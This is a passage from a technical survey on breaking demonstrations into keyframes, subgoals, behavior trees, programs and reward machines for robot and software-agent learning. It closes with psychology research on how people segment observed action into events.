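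| Insertion, simulated, scripted demonstrations | 32 | 57 |
| Insertion, simulated, human demonstrations | 20 | 30 |
| Handing over a screwdriver, real | 84 | 92 |
| Wiping a table, real | 92 | 96 |
| Making coffee, real | 36 | 64 |

The benefit of waypoints depends on the amount of data. On a simulated task of placing a square nut on a rod, waypoints raised the success rate of a different method, Diffusion Policy, from 44% to 62% with 30 demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, it succeeded about 95% of the time with or without waypoints. The benefit also depends on the type of policy. Waypoints worsened the performance of a simple policy that predicts an average, possibly because similar recordings can produce different waypoints and the policy may aim somewhere between them.

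AWE's error measure considers only distance from the line, so it can miss movements that retrace a path. Suppose the corridor robot walks from cell 1 to cell 5, back to cell 1 and then to cell 5 again. A straight line from 1 to 5 passes through every cell it visited, so the error is zero and the extra lap is lost. Wiping back and forth along one line would also shrink to a single stroke. *VIEW* (2024), which extracts waypoints from videos of human hands, uses a *synchronized* distance between each position and the interpolated position at the same moment. After four of the twelve steps, the robot is in cell 5 but the interpolation puts it at about 2.3, so this measure detects the extra lap.

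### Keyframes from rules and from people

James and Davison (2021), in *Q-attention*, choose keyframes with the same kind of rule that segments many robot datasets. A recorded moment is a keyframe if the gripper opens or closes, or if the arm nearly stops, as it often does before a grasp or between phases. PerAct, a later system by Shridhar, Manuelli and Fox, uses a similar rule.

James and Davison's robot first picks a pixel in the camera image, crops a small area around it, and predicts the gripper's next pose from the crop. Keyframes provide the training examples for choosing the pixel. The program calculates where the gripper's next keyframe position appears in the current image and uses that pixel as an example. It also adds training examples that lead from every fifth recorded moment to the next keyframe. The robot learned eight simulated tasks on which all the comparison methods failed.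 Those methods received the same keyframes, so keyframes alone weren't enough. But *Coarse-to-Fine Q-attention* (2021), which extends the approach to three-dimensional space, describes finding keyframes as crucial for training.

Shi and colleagues tested a similar rule on 200 recordings of a robot lifting a cube. They adjusted the settings so that each method selected a similar number of states, then replayed each recording by moving the arm through only those states. The arm completed the task less consistently with the rule's keyframes, or with states taken at fixed intervals, than with AWE's waypoints. James and Davison probably had more success partly because motion-planning software generates the demonstrations in their benchmark, with clean stops between stages, while people who steer a robot by hand hesitate and merge one movement into the next. James and Davison expected harder tasks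 to need more conditions or a learned rule.

Rules can also track the object instead of the robot. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026), which teaches a robot hand from one video of a person, looks for the moments of contact, interaction and detachment. It marks contact at the first moment when the object has moved more than a set distance from its original position and stays displaced for 50 consecutive frames. This rule needs no record of the person's grip, but it misses contact meant to keep an object in place.

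The demonstrator can also supply the keyframes. In Akgun and colleagues' *Keyframe-based Learning from Demonstration* (2012), a teacher guides the robot by hand and indicates which poses to record. These keyframes are better evidence of what the teacher considered important, although the teacher may also mark a pose just to steer the arm past an obstacle. Shi and colleagues argue that asking people for labels may limit how much data one can collect.

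### Shifts in a learned embedding

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a network computes from an image, so that related images get similar lists. Some networks learn their embeddings from short videos of people doing one thing, such as opening a drawer. In such a video, the distance between the current frame's embedding and the final frame's tends to shrink steadily. This pattern breaks down in a longer video with several steps, and *Universal Visual Decomposer* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the breaks to find subgoals.

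Their method, UVD, works backward. It takes the last frame $o_t$ as the goal and finds the latest earlier frame $o_h$ for which

$$d(o_h,o_t)<d(o_{h+1},o_t)$$

where $d$ is the distance between embeddings. From $o_h$ to the next frame, the video moves away from the goal, so $o_h$ probably belongs to an earlier step. It becomes the new goal, and the search repeats from there. Suppose a video has seven frames whose distances to the last one are 6, 5, 4, 6, 4, 2 and 0. Going backward, the distance rises to 6 at frame 4 and then drops to 4 at frame 3, so frame 3 is the next subgoal. Real distances are noisy, so UVD smooths them and requires a minimum gap between subgoals.

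The main test used a simulated kitchen in which people had operated four of seven objects in 24 orders. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 16 orders and tested them on the other eight. The comparison policy received only the final frame as its goal. The table shows results on the unseen orders, first without and then with UVD's subgoals.

| Embedding | Trained on | Full success (%) | Steps completed (%) |
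|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | Video | 3.5 → 18.8 | 23.6 → 56.6 |
| LIV | Video | 0.8 → 6.6 | 11.6 → 49.6 |
| R3M | Video | 1.4 → 8.4 | 22.3 → 42.7 |
| CLIP | Images | 0.5 → 7.3 | 11.9 → 40.3 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 1.2 → 5.5 | 26.1 → 44.6 |

UVD made almost no difference to the full success rate with VIP on the orders seen in training (73.6% and 73.7%). Zhang and colleagues expected VIP and LIV to gain the most on new orders because their training makes distance track progress most directly. The number of steps completed supports this, but the full success rate does not clearly support it, since CLIP, which was not trained on video, gained slightly more than LIV.

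UVD's policies also had an informational advantage, since they saw pictures of the intermediate stages of the new sequence. To check whether the choice of frames mattered, Zhang and colleagues replaced UVD's subgoals with random frames or with frames from a fixed window ahead, and both did worse in every setting. In another experiment, a robot tried to learn a four-step task by trial and error from a single video with no recorded actions. It never succeeded when rewarded only for approaching the final frame, but it succeeded 65% of the time on average when rewarded for approaching each of UVD's subgoals in turn.

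The results on a real robot were weaker. In three tasks, the robot started with one step already done, such as fries on the plate. It succeeded in 25%, 25% and 15% of 20 attempts with UVD, and never without it. All these tests took place in full view of the camera. Zhang and colleagues warn that the subgoals may make less sense in navigation, where much of the environment is out of sight.

### Where importance and aim come apart

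Suppose a person carries a cup in a straight line across a table, pauses to hold it still under a tap, continues along the same line, and then goes around a lamp to reach a shelf. AWE puts at least one waypoint beside the lamp, because the path bends there, and none at the tap, because the cup stays on the line. But the person stopped at the tap to fill the cup, and went beside the lamp only to get around it. A gripper rule finds neither place. A speed rule finds the tap but would also mark any hesitation elsewhere. UVD might find the tap if the embedding responds to the water level.

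Shi and colleagues' table-wiping task includes a real example of this. The robot's left arm presses on a roll of paper towels to hold it still while the right arm tears off a sheet. A waypoint can record where the left arm ends up, but the arm must also keep the roll in place throughout the tearing. A single state cannot express that requirement, just as it cannot express keeping a cup level.

### Keyframes for language-model agents

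Keyframes can also make a demonstration short enough for a vision-language model to process. In *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an agent based on GPT-6 Astra the keyframes from one demonstration of its task in a different scene. The agent plans the task and delegates the difficult movements to a separate *vision-language-action* policy, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions.

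Before acting, the agent sees 16 keyframes, mostly from around grasps and releases, and a written summary of the phases in between. During the task it can request a clip of up to 20 frames of any phase or event. The researchers compared this setup with simpler ones on their longest simulated tasks, after either changing the instruction or swapping object positions.

| What the agent receives | Success, changed instruction (%) | Success, swapped positions (%) |
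|---|---|---|
| Text notes from earlier attempts | 85 | 72 |
| Notes and keyframes | 86 | 74 |
| Notes and the whole video | 84 | 66 |
| Notes, keyframes, phases and clips on request | 90 | 84 |

Each result with a demonstration comes from 50 attempts, so one attempt changes the success rate by two points, and the gain from keyframes alone is negligible. The full system's ten-point lead over keyframes is a difference of only five attempts. The direction of the results is still plausible, because a keyframe shows when the gripper closed but may not show enough of how. In one episode, the robot closed its gripper on top of a coffee pot and failed to pick it up. The agent requested the clip of that grasp, which showed the demonstrator using the handle, and succeeded on its next try.

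Bao and colleagues read the messages that accompanied 100 of these requests and found that 68 came after something had gone wrong. The clips did not always help. Failed attempts averaged 21.2 clip views, compared with 4.3 in successful ones, because the agent kept watching a step that the robot could not perform. The system detects events from the gripper and the joints of doors and drawers, so pushing, wiping and pouring can produce no events to index.

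## Task programs, behavior trees and automata inferred from demonstrations

A list of keyframes or subgoals describes one fixed sequence of events. Suppose a person clears three cups from a table by carrying each one to a tray, and empties the second before putting it down because it still has coffee in it. The list has seven entries: hold cup 1, put it on the tray, hold cup 2, empty it, and so on. A robot that follows this list leaves a cup behind if there are four on the table. If the coffee is in the third cup instead, the robot puts that cup on the tray without emptying it.

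A *predicate* is a statement about objects that is true or false at a given moment, such as "the cup is full". Predicates make it possible to describe a branch (pour out the cup only if it is full), a loop (continue until every cup is on the tray) and a partial order (each cup must be empty before it goes on the tray, but the cups can go in any order). But a person has to supply the predicates, or a program has to learn them.

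### One task in four notations

A *behavior tree* arranges a robot's actions under nodes that control which one runs. A *sequence* runs its children in order and stops at the first that fails. A *fallback* also runs them in order but stops at the first that succeeds. The leaves are conditions, which check a predicate, and actions. This tree clears the table:

```
Fallback
  Condition: every cup is on the tray
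  Sequence
    Fallback
      Condition: holding a cup
      Action: pick up the nearest cup
    Fallback
      Condition: the cup is empty
      Action: pour it out
    Action: put the cup on the tray
```

The robot checks the tree from the top many times per second. If someone knocks the cup out of its gripper, "holding a cup" becomes false and the robot picks up a cup again. The demonstrations don't have to include this recovery. The first condition shouldn't be "no cups on the table", because the robot would then stop with the last cup still in its gripper.

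A program with a loop is shorter:

```
for cup in cups_on(table):
    pick(cup)
    if full(cup): pour_out(cup)
    place(cup, tray)
```

As written, the program does not check whether each step worked, so it continues after dropping a cup. It also handles the cups in the order they are listed.

*Linear temporal logic* describes which courses of events are acceptable without describing how to produce them. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually" and $\mathbf{U}$ for "until". The formula for the cups is

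$$\bigwedge_{c}\Big[\mathbf{F}\,\text{tray}(c)\;\wedge\;\big(\neg\,\text{tray}(c)\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{empty}(c)\big)\Big]$$

Every cup $c$ must eventually be on the tray, but must stay off the tray until the cup is empty. The formula does not specify the order of the cups, and a planner has to find the movements.

A *reward machine* keeps track of progress, like the flag in the corridor example. It has a set of nodes, a rule for moving between them and a rule for giving rewards. A labeling function $L$ turns each state into a label, and the label determines the next node. Suppose every cup is full and the recorded state contains only the robot's position. The machine then needs three nodes:

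| Node | Stage of the task | Label that ends it | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a cup | At the table | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Carrying a full cup | At the sink | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | Carrying an empty cup | At the tray | 1 | 1 |

Any other label leaves the node unchanged. The state and node together form an ordinary MDP. If the state already recorded where every cup was and what it contained, this task would not need a machine.

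### Behavior trees from decision rules

French and colleagues (2019) built behavior trees from decision rules learned from demonstrations. A standard way to learn such rules is to record which predicates were true at each decision, then repeatedly split the decisions by whichever predicate best separates the actions.

The person clearing three cups made seven decisions: three to pick up a cup, one to pour and three to place a cup on the tray. Before any split, the uncertainty about the action is 1.45 bits. Splitting by "holding a cup" removes 0.99 bits, because every decision made with an empty hand was to pick something up. Splitting by "the cup is full" removes only 0.47 bits. The method therefore splits by "holding a cup" first, then uses "the cup is full" to separate pouring from placing. Each of the three resulting rules becomes a sequence of conditions followed by an action, and a fallback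 tries the sequences in turn. The recording must also include the decision to stop, or the tree will have no rule for stopping.

If the vocabulary lacks "full", the four decisions made while holding a cup look the same. The demonstrator placed the cup in three of them, so the best available rule is to place it every time. That rule matches six of the demonstrator's seven decisions, but it puts a full cup of coffee on the tray. More demonstrations with the same predicates would not correct it.

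A behavior tree can become unwieldy if the examples aren't merged. The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) describes a method for video games in which a designer controls a character and the software turns the recordings into a tree that the designer can edit. As with whole-recording skills, the method stores the recordings without finding what they share. Each one becomes its own subtree, so the tree easily grows very large.

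*CoBT* (2024) builds a behavior tree from a single demonstration. It divides the recording into elementary actions and compares the predicates at the start and end of each segment. Predicates that hold at the start become candidate preconditions, and those that change become effects. When the person lifts a cup, for example, "the hand is empty" is a precondition and "holding the cup" is an effect. This works if the robot can observe everything relevant and only the demonstrator's actions change anything. But one example cannot show which starting conditions were necessary and which were incidental, such as a radio being on.

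Other ambiguities appear only when the robot runs the tree, for example when the demonstration involved one cup and the new table has two. In *Interactive Disambiguation for Behavior Tree Execution* (2022), the robot asks a person which one to use.

### Programs and formulas that fit the same example

Program synthesis searches a small programming language for a program consistent with the examples. PROLEX (Patton et al., 2024) uses it to infer programs for long robot tasks, including programs with loops and branches, from a few demonstrations. The search is hard partly because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length and because too many of them fit the demonstrations.

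Suppose a single demonstration shows a red cup and then a blue cup going to the tray, while a plate stays on the table. "Move every cup", "move the red cup and then the blue one", "move everything except plates" and "move the two smallest objects" all reproduce it. A second demonstration with a green cup and a lamp could rule out three of them. Preferring short programs helps avoid those that list individual objects, but it can also favor a program that is too general. If the table had held only cups, "move everything" would also have fit the demonstration and been shorter than "move every cup", so the robot would have put a lamp on the tray the next time it saw one.

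The same problem arises with temporal formulas. Shah and colleagues (2018) treat it as Bayesian inference over possible formulas. A formula that permits fewer sequences of events gives each one a higher probability, so demonstrations that satisfy it support it more strongly.

For example, a person may move cups A, B and C in that order. One formula permits all six orders, and another requires A, then B, then C. If the person chooses at random among the permitted orders, the demonstration has a probability of 1/6 under the first formula and 1 under the second. If the strict order has a prior probability of 10%, its posterior probability is 40% after one such demonstration and 80% after two. One demonstration in a different order would rule out the strict order, unless the model allows for mistakes.

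This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that people choose at random. Someone who habitually works from left to right will produce the same order every time without caring about it, and the posterior for the strict formula will approach certainty.

### Reward machines from raw trajectories

Most methods for learning reward machines need the labeling function in advance, so someone must already have decided which facts about a state matter, such as being at the sink. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers the labels and the transitions between nodes together, without observing labels or rewards. It assumes access to the *history policy* $\pi(a\mid s,\tau)$, the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$ after every possible earlier sequence of states $\tau$.

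Their inference rests on one observation. If the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two different histories, the machine must be in different nodes:

$$\pi(a\mid s,\tau)\neq\pi(a\mid s,\tau')\;\Longrightarrow\;\delta^*(L(\tau))\neq\delta^*(L(\tau'))$$

Here $\delta^*$ gives the node the machine reaches after reading a sequence of labels. Suppose the cup-clearing robot passes through the middle of the kitchen on every trip, continuing to the sink if it came from the table and to the tray if it came from the sink. The two histories therefore lead to different nodes, which rules out every machine with only one node. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a *negative example*. They encode all the pairs as constraints on yes-or-no variables, such as whether a given state has a given label, and use a standard solver to find every machine that satisfies them.

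They also prove that with $|S|$ states and at most $u$ nodes, histories longer than $|S|u^2$ add no further constraints. If the true machine and a candidate run side by side, there are at most $|S|u^2$ combinations of state, true node and candidate node, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the steps between the repetitions doesn't change where either machine ends up, so any error in the candidate that a longer history reveals also shows up in a shorter one.

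In one experiment, a simulated robot patrolled four rooms on a 4-by-4 grid. The bound for a four-node machine is $16\times4^2=256$ steps, but histories of nine steps were enough. The solver returned 36 machines that differed only in the numbering of nodes and labels. Even nine-step histories produced about 414 million negative examples, which took up 24.8 GB.

The active version of the method chooses which histories to examine. It starts with short histories, keeps a sample of the machines that still fit, and looks for pairs of histories where the sample is most evenly split on whether both lead to the same node. If the demonstrator acts differently after the two histories, the machines that put them in the same node must be wrong. If the demonstrator acts the same way, neither group is ruled out, because different nodes can share an action.

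With a sample of 200 machines, Shehab and colleagues reached the correct set in 29 of 30 trials by the time the histories were 13 steps long. Their method stored about 292,000 negative examples and took roughly half as long as the exhaustive search. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 candidates on average.

These results show what unlimited behavioral data could identify. The method recovers the memory that the demonstrator's policy needs, but it cannot distinguish two machines that produce the same policy, however long the histories are. It numbers the nodes but does not interpret them, and finding the reward values takes a separate inverse reinforcement learning step. If the user allows more nodes than the task needs, larger machines that split one stage into two can also fit, so Shehab and colleagues define the target as the machine with the fewest nodes.

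A real demonstration contains much less information than a history policy because it shows only one action after each history. A different action when the same history recurs may be a mistake. Shehab and colleagues describe their work as a foundation and leave finite data and larger environments for later.

### Rational Inverse Reasoning

Many programs can fit the same demonstrations. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) compares them by how sensible the demonstration would have been if each program described the task. The method, RIR, uses one to three demonstrations. It first reconstructs the objects and their positions from camera images. A vision-language model then proposes several short Python programs, and a planner scores them.

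Each program takes a scene and returns a task for the planner, built from three elements: achieve some predicates, achieve several things in order, or achieve something while maintaining a constraint. A program for clearing cups could find all the cups in the scene and return "achieve every cup on the tray, keeping each upright". In a new kitchen, the same program finds different cups and the planner works out new movements.

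The score has two levels. The planner first chooses a strategy $\hat\pi$, such as picking up the cup and placing it on the tray, and then a detailed movement $\tau$. The probability of the demonstration under program $E$ is

$$P(\tau\mid E)=\sum_{\hat\pi}P(\tau\mid\hat\pi,E)\,P(\hat\pi\mid E)$$

Both factors use a softmax, so cheaper movements and better strategies are exponentially more likely. To judge a strategy, the planner samples $N$ ways of carrying it out and computes

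$$F(\hat\pi)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}v_j\,e^{-\beta C_j}\Big]$$

where $C_j$ is the cost of movement $j$ and $v_j$ is 1 if the movement is possible and 0 otherwise. A lower $F$ is better. With $\beta=1$, a strategy whose 100 samples all work at a cost of 5 has $F=5$. A strategy with only one workable sample, at a cost of 3, has $F\approx7.6$. The first is more likely, because people tend to prefer plans that don't depend on a lucky movement.

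The planner also generates strategies that the demonstrator could have used but did not. Suppose the person takes a detour past the sink while carrying a cup to the tray, and the detour has $F=16$ while the direct strategy has $F=10$. With the strategy parameter at 0.5, as in the researchers' simulations, someone who only wanted the cup on the tray would take the detour about 5% of the time. Someone who wanted it at the sink first would have to take it, so the detour is about 21 times as likely under the program that includes the sink. If the sink were on the direct route, the demonstration would do little to distinguish the two programs.

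Constraints need a separate correction. A planner required to keep a mug upright samples only upright movements, which makes the constraint look easy to satisfy. RIR instead samples movements for the task without the constraint and counts how many satisfy it. If only 2 in 100 equally efficient movements keep the mug upright, a demonstration that does so is 50 times as likely under the program that requires it as under the program that doesn't. For complex programs, RIR adds the requirements one at a time and multiplies the ratios.

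The vision-language model receives the scores and a diagnosis of what went wrong, then proposes revised programs. In a tidying task, one proposal put the utensils in a cup before putting the other items in a bowl. The planner reported that the demonstration had completed these stages in the opposite order. Another proposal had the right order, and the model refined it by requiring the utensils to be upright, giving common sense as the reason. Three rounds were usually enough in simulation. The final scores rank only the programs that the model proposed, so a correct program outside that set cannot be selected.

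RIR also gives zero probability to any program whose goal the demonstrator never reached. If someone holds a mug over a coaster and then changes their mind, RIR cannot infer that they meant to put it there. BNIRL has a similar limitation because its candidate subgoals come from the states in the recording.

Zandonati and colleagues first tested RIR on 35 simulated tasks that involved moving shapes around a tabletop. Some were simple, such as moving the red circle to a corner. Ten involved conditions, counting or sorting, such as moving the circles if there is a triangle and the boxes otherwise. The comparison method used the same vision-language model, which revised its answers without the planner's scores. The table shows how often the inferred program produced the correct result in a new scene.

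| Tasks | Demonstrations | RIR (%) | Without rationality scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30 | 19 |
| Spatial | 3 | 59 | 22 |
| With conditions, counting or sorting | 3 | 24 | 14 |

Two extra demonstrations nearly doubled RIR's success on the spatial tasks but barely helped the other method. This supports RIR's design, because a method that can weigh evidence should benefit from more data. People also described the tasks after watching the same videos. RIR matched their performance when allowed five programs and exceeded it with ten, but the comparison is uneven because each person gave only one answer.

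On a real robot arm, RIR inferred the right program for three of four tasks, with either one or three demonstrations. In new scenes, its plans achieved the demonstrator's aim 42% of the time with one demonstration and 57% with three. Zandonati and colleagues report gains of 34 and 28 percentage points, respectively, over baselines that combine a vision-language model with planning. Removing the rationality scores cut success with three demonstrations by 47 points, to 10%, so the reported 28-point gain must be over a stronger baseline. None of the alternatives inferred a correct program for any task, and their successes were coincidental.

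The gains are large, but four tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. These percentages also count correct plans even if the robot failed to carry them out. The robot executed its plans without checking them along the way, and most execution failures were missed or dropped grasps.

### Learning the predicates

RIR uses fixed sets of goal predicates, including "in", "on" and "holding", and of actions for picking, moving and placing. Its programs can query a vision-language model to find out which objects are fluffy, but they cannot set a goal that the planner cannot represent. *SymSkill* (Shao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead learns the predicates and skills together from unsegmented recordings.

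SymSkill splits a recording at the points where objects start and stop moving. It uses a vision-language model to identify, from frames of each segment, the object that the moving one is heading for. It then models the moving object's usual position and orientation relative to that target. If cups tend to end up in a certain range of positions relative to the tray, that range becomes a predicate, which a person would call "cup on tray".

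The next step learns *operators*, which tell a planner when it can use a skill and what the skill changes. SymSkill groups transitions that have the same effects. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the sets of predicates that hold before and after a transition, then

$$\text{preconditions}=\bigcap s_0,\qquad \text{added effects}=\bigcap\,(s_1\setminus s_0)$$

where the intersections run over all the transitions in the group. A precondition is thus anything that was true every time.

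SymSkill learned 11 operators from about five minutes of a person playing with kitchen objects. One correctly ruled out taking food from a pan until the lid was on the dish rack. Another allowed the robot to take an object from the red plate only if the white plate held something, as it had in every example. Shao and colleagues present this condition as structure specific to the dataset, but it is more plausibly an accident. A single example of taking something from the red plate while the white one was empty would remove it. Even the lid rule is too narrow, since the lid could just as well be on the table.

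In simulation, SymSkill learned 12 short kitchen tasks from 5 to 10 demonstrations each and succeeded in 85% of trials. The researchers limited the variation, for example by keeping only cabinets that open to the left. SymSkill also records which predicates hold throughout each skill. During execution, it checks these predicates and the skill's effects, and replans when a check fails. Without this checking and replanning, success fell to 65% overall, and from 100% to 40% on moving an object from a cabinet to the counter. The learned symbols are useful for detecting and repairing failures, whether or not they match the demonstrator's concepts. SymSkill could also combine its operators to take cheese from a cabinet and close the door, a sequence nobody had demonstrated, although the researchers specified the goal by hand.

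Shao and colleagues compared SymSkill with an earlier method that generates many candidate predicates and keeps those that best explain the data. On two tasks, the earlier method kept accidental predicates, and its candidates often omitted the contacts that mattered. SymSkill also defines predicates by relative position, but it considers only the moving object's position relative to the gripper and to the object it is heading for, so it does not have to select among many candidates. Because a full cup and an empty one can have the same position relative to the tray, SymSkill could not learn when to pour out the coffee.

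### Hierarchical demonstrations for software agents

Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, tested whether language-model agents that operate software benefit from seeing the structure of a demonstration they read as text. They gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 a set of tasks in Google Slides. In one condition, the agent received a plain numbered list of the recorded clicks and keystrokes, and in another, the same actions grouped under named subgoals such as "Open text box tool". Fixed rules formed the groups, mostly by splitting the recording where the user moved to a different part of the interface or switched from navigating to typing.

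Demonstrations made no difference on 42 precisely worded tasks. On 43 vague ones, such as "make this slide look more professional", the agent succeeded on 76.7% without a demonstration, 86.0% with the plain list and 90.7% with the groups. Adding preconditions, effects and parameters to the groups did not help further.

Xing and colleagues conclude that hierarchical structure beats flat lists, but their significance tests compare each format with no demonstration. The agent succeeded on 39 tasks with the grouped demonstrations and 37 with the plain list, and an exact test on the two tasks that changed gives $p=0.5$. Counting every attempt separately, it succeeded 113 times out of 129 with the groups and 110 times with the list. The six tasks that the grouped demonstrations made possible also succeeded with the plain list. The agent had already completed the other two tasks every time without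 help, but the plain list confused it, and the grouping mostly undid that harm.

Grouping may still be worthwhile, since it requires no extra work from the user. But the experiment covers one model and one application, and it does not separate the effect of grouping from that of naming. A heading such as "Open text box tool" gives the purpose of four otherwise obscure keystrokes, and the same text might have helped the agent just as much if it had appeared as a comment in the plain list.

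## How people divide observed action into goals and steps

Researchers often score a program's segmentation against boundaries that people marked by hand. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people choose these boundaries, and some of their explanations closely resemble the methods in earlier sections. Here, *intention* means what an actor is actually trying to do.

### Pressing a button at each boundary

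In 1973, Newtson introduced a method that psychologists still use. People watch a film of an everyday activity, such as a man filling out a questionnaire, and press a button whenever one meaningful event ends and another begins. The researcher can ask them to mark either the largest or the smallest units that seem natural. *Event Perception* (Zacks, Speer and colleagues, 2007) reviews the results and reports that viewers generally agree about where the boundaries are and tend to mark the same places when they repeat the task.

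The agreement is far from complete. In *Attentional Profiles Linked to Event Segmentation Are Robust to Missing Information*, Kosie and Baldwin report a correlation of 0.46 between the judgments of 22 participants and those of two expert coders. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the events themselves. According to *Episodes, Events, and Models*, Newtson suggested that boundaries range from sharp to fuzzy. *The Relationship between Event Boundary Strength and Pattern Shifts across the Cortical Hierarchy* supports him with the finding that a separate group of people gave higher strength ratings to the boundaries that more viewers had marked.

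People also see large events as made up of smaller ones. Zacks and Tversky (1997), in *What's Happening?*, showed 32 students films of someone making a bed, washing dishes, assembling a saxophone and fertilizing houseplants. Each student marked the largest units of activity on one viewing and the smallest on another. If the large units are made up of the small ones, each large-unit boundary should be close to a small-unit boundary. The average distance was 2.5 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds expected by chance, and the boundaries were closer for the familiar activities.

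In *Perceiving, Remembering, and Communicating Structure in Events*, Zacks, Tversky and Iyer (2001) again found that fine units nested in coarse ones. The nesting was stronger when viewers described each unit as they watched. After every press, the students in the 1997 study also had to say what had just happened, so describing the films may have produced some of the nesting in that study.

Alignment in time doesn't prove that viewers group steps by their purpose, since viewers could mark both kinds of boundary at a long pause. The descriptions are further evidence, because readers who knew nothing about the study could clearly see the hierarchical structure in them.

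### Boundaries where prediction fails

Zacks and colleagues explain these findings with *event segmentation theory*. They propose that a viewer keeps a stable summary of the current activity in working memory, called an *event model*, and uses it to predict what will happen next. If $x_t$ is what the viewer perceives at time $t$ and $m$ is the event model, we can write the prediction error as

$$e_t=\|x_t-f(x_{t-1},m)\|$$

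where $f$ is the prediction. While the error stays low, the event model doesn't change. When the error rises sharply, the viewer discards the model, takes in more information from the scene and forms a new one. The viewer perceives this update as a boundary.

While a man is scraping plates, for example, observers can easily predict his next movement from his rhythm, his apparent goal and what people usually do. After the last plate, none of these helps much, so prediction error rises. The theory explains nesting by proposing that people track errors over several spans of time at once. A brief rise at the end of each plate produces a fine boundary, and a longer rise at the end of the dishwashing produces a coarse one.

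Niekum and colleagues' method for robots also splits a recording at the points where a rule for predicting the next position stops working. Their rule uses only recent motion, while an event model can include the actor's goal and the viewer's knowledge of similar activities.

Zacks and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence for the theory. In one study, researchers counted how many of an actor's joints moved more than 45 degrees in each second and found more movement around event boundaries than within events. Goals also matter. Babies of 10 to 11 months watched an everyday activity repeatedly, then saw it again with a pause added. They looked longer when the pause interrupted an action than when it came as a goal was completed, which suggests they found the interruption more surprising.

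Boundaries also affect memory. When researchers cut stretches between boundaries out of a film, viewers remembered it about as well as the uncut version, but they remembered it less well when the cuts removed the boundaries. Commercial breaks improved later recall if they came at a boundary and impaired it if they came elsewhere. In another study, people watched a film of someone assembling a TV cart and then built one. Those whose fine and coarse boundaries nested more closely did better, although they may have understood the task better.

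These experiments show that boundaries matter, but none of them measures prediction error directly. Reynolds and colleagues therefore built a neural network that predicts the positions of 18 points on a moving body. Its errors were larger between actions than within them, and it learned to update its event model at those moments without any labels. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the training data contained complete actions in random order, so the transitions were bound to be harder to predict than the actions.

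Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly by using GPT-2 to calculate two measures of prediction error throughout three recorded stories, in which listeners also marked event boundaries. *Surprisal* is high when a word is improbable given the words before it. *Bayesian surprise* is high when a word greatly changes the predictions about what comes next. For example, a dog's unusual name may be hard to predict without changing the listener's expectations much. Boundaries coincided with rises in Bayesian surprise but not in surprisal, so an unexpected event may not be enough to create a boundary if the viewer's expectations stay the same.

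People may also mark a boundary before they make any error. *Development of Event Segmentation in Language and Cognition* mentions proposals that people can form boundaries by anticipating a change. A viewer who sees the pile of plates shrinking knows that the scraping is about to end without knowing what will follow. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 18 hours of everyday activities and tested it on another 3.5 hours. One version started a new event when its prediction error was large, and the other when its uncertainty about its prediction was high. Both approached human segmentation, and the version based on uncertainty came somewhat closer.

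Michelmann and colleagues (2023) asked a language model from the GPT-3 family to divide stories into events. On average, the model's boundaries were closer to the consensus of human listeners than an individual listener's were. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a consensus averages out individual lapses and habits. *Generic Event Boundary Detection* (Shou, Lei and colleagues, 2021) introduced a video benchmark whose boundaries don't depend on a fixed list of actions. A program that does well on it has learned where people see boundaries, but it may not find them the way people do.

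### Movements that recur together

Babies can't have much knowledge of other people's plans, so psychologists have looked for simpler cues that babies could use to divide up action. One cue is that some movements regularly follow others. A hand that reaches for a doorknob usually grasps it next, but after the door opens the person could do many things. Levine, Buchsbaum and colleagues, in *Finding Events in a Continuous World*, suggest that babies first learn to segment action from regularities like this, which let them predict what comes next without prior knowledge.

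In ordinary life, regular sequences of movement go together with goals, because people reach and grasp in order to get something. Baldwin and colleagues (2008) separated them by joining short clips of unrelated movements into arbitrary "actions" and showing these to adults in a continuous film. The adults could later tell the actions from *part-actions*, sequences that started in one action and ended in the next. Stahl and colleagues (2014) found that babies aged 7 to 9 months also distinguished the two, looking longer at part-actions.

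Buchsbaum, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Action Structure and Causal Relationships in Continuous Sequences of Human Action*, tested whether people also segment such films while watching. The films showed someone handling a bottle in 12 ways, such as shaking it, blowing into it or wiping the top. They grouped these movements into four actions of three movements each. The movements within an action always came in the same order, and each action was equally likely to be followed by any of the other three. After 43 students had watched for 23 minutes, they saw a new film made from the same actions and pressed a key wherever they thought one action ended and the next began. They were correct 48% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

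The students did modestly better than chance overall, and only 21 did significantly better individually. Combining many people's judgments gave a much clearer result. In an online version, 43% of each participant's marks were correct on average. When the researchers kept only the places that unusually many participants had marked, 77% were correct, but these covered only 42% of the true boundaries.

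The effects of actions provide another cue. In another experiment, every possible sequence of three movements was about equally common, but one sequence always produced a musical sound. People identified that sequence almost perfectly. They also said its movements went together better than those of other sequences, although they didn't find it more familiar. Knowing what a sequence caused evidently made it seem more like a single action.

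Buchsbaum and colleagues explain this with a Bayesian model that infers boundaries and causes together. Its prior over actions is a version of the Chinese restaurant process, so it favors a small vocabulary of repeated actions. A few actions are causes, which produce an effect with probability $\omega$, and an effect occurs anywhere else with probability $\varepsilon$. With $\omega=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, a sound is 900 times as likely just after a causal action as in the middle of an action, so the model can place a boundary at a sound even where the usual pattern of movements continues.

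To test the model, the researchers put the two cues in conflict by making the sound always follow one particular part-action. People rated this part-action as more coherent than other part-actions and about as coherent as the true actions. If they had used the sound only to judge causes and the regularities only to judge boundaries, it should have seemed causal but no more coherent than any other part-action.

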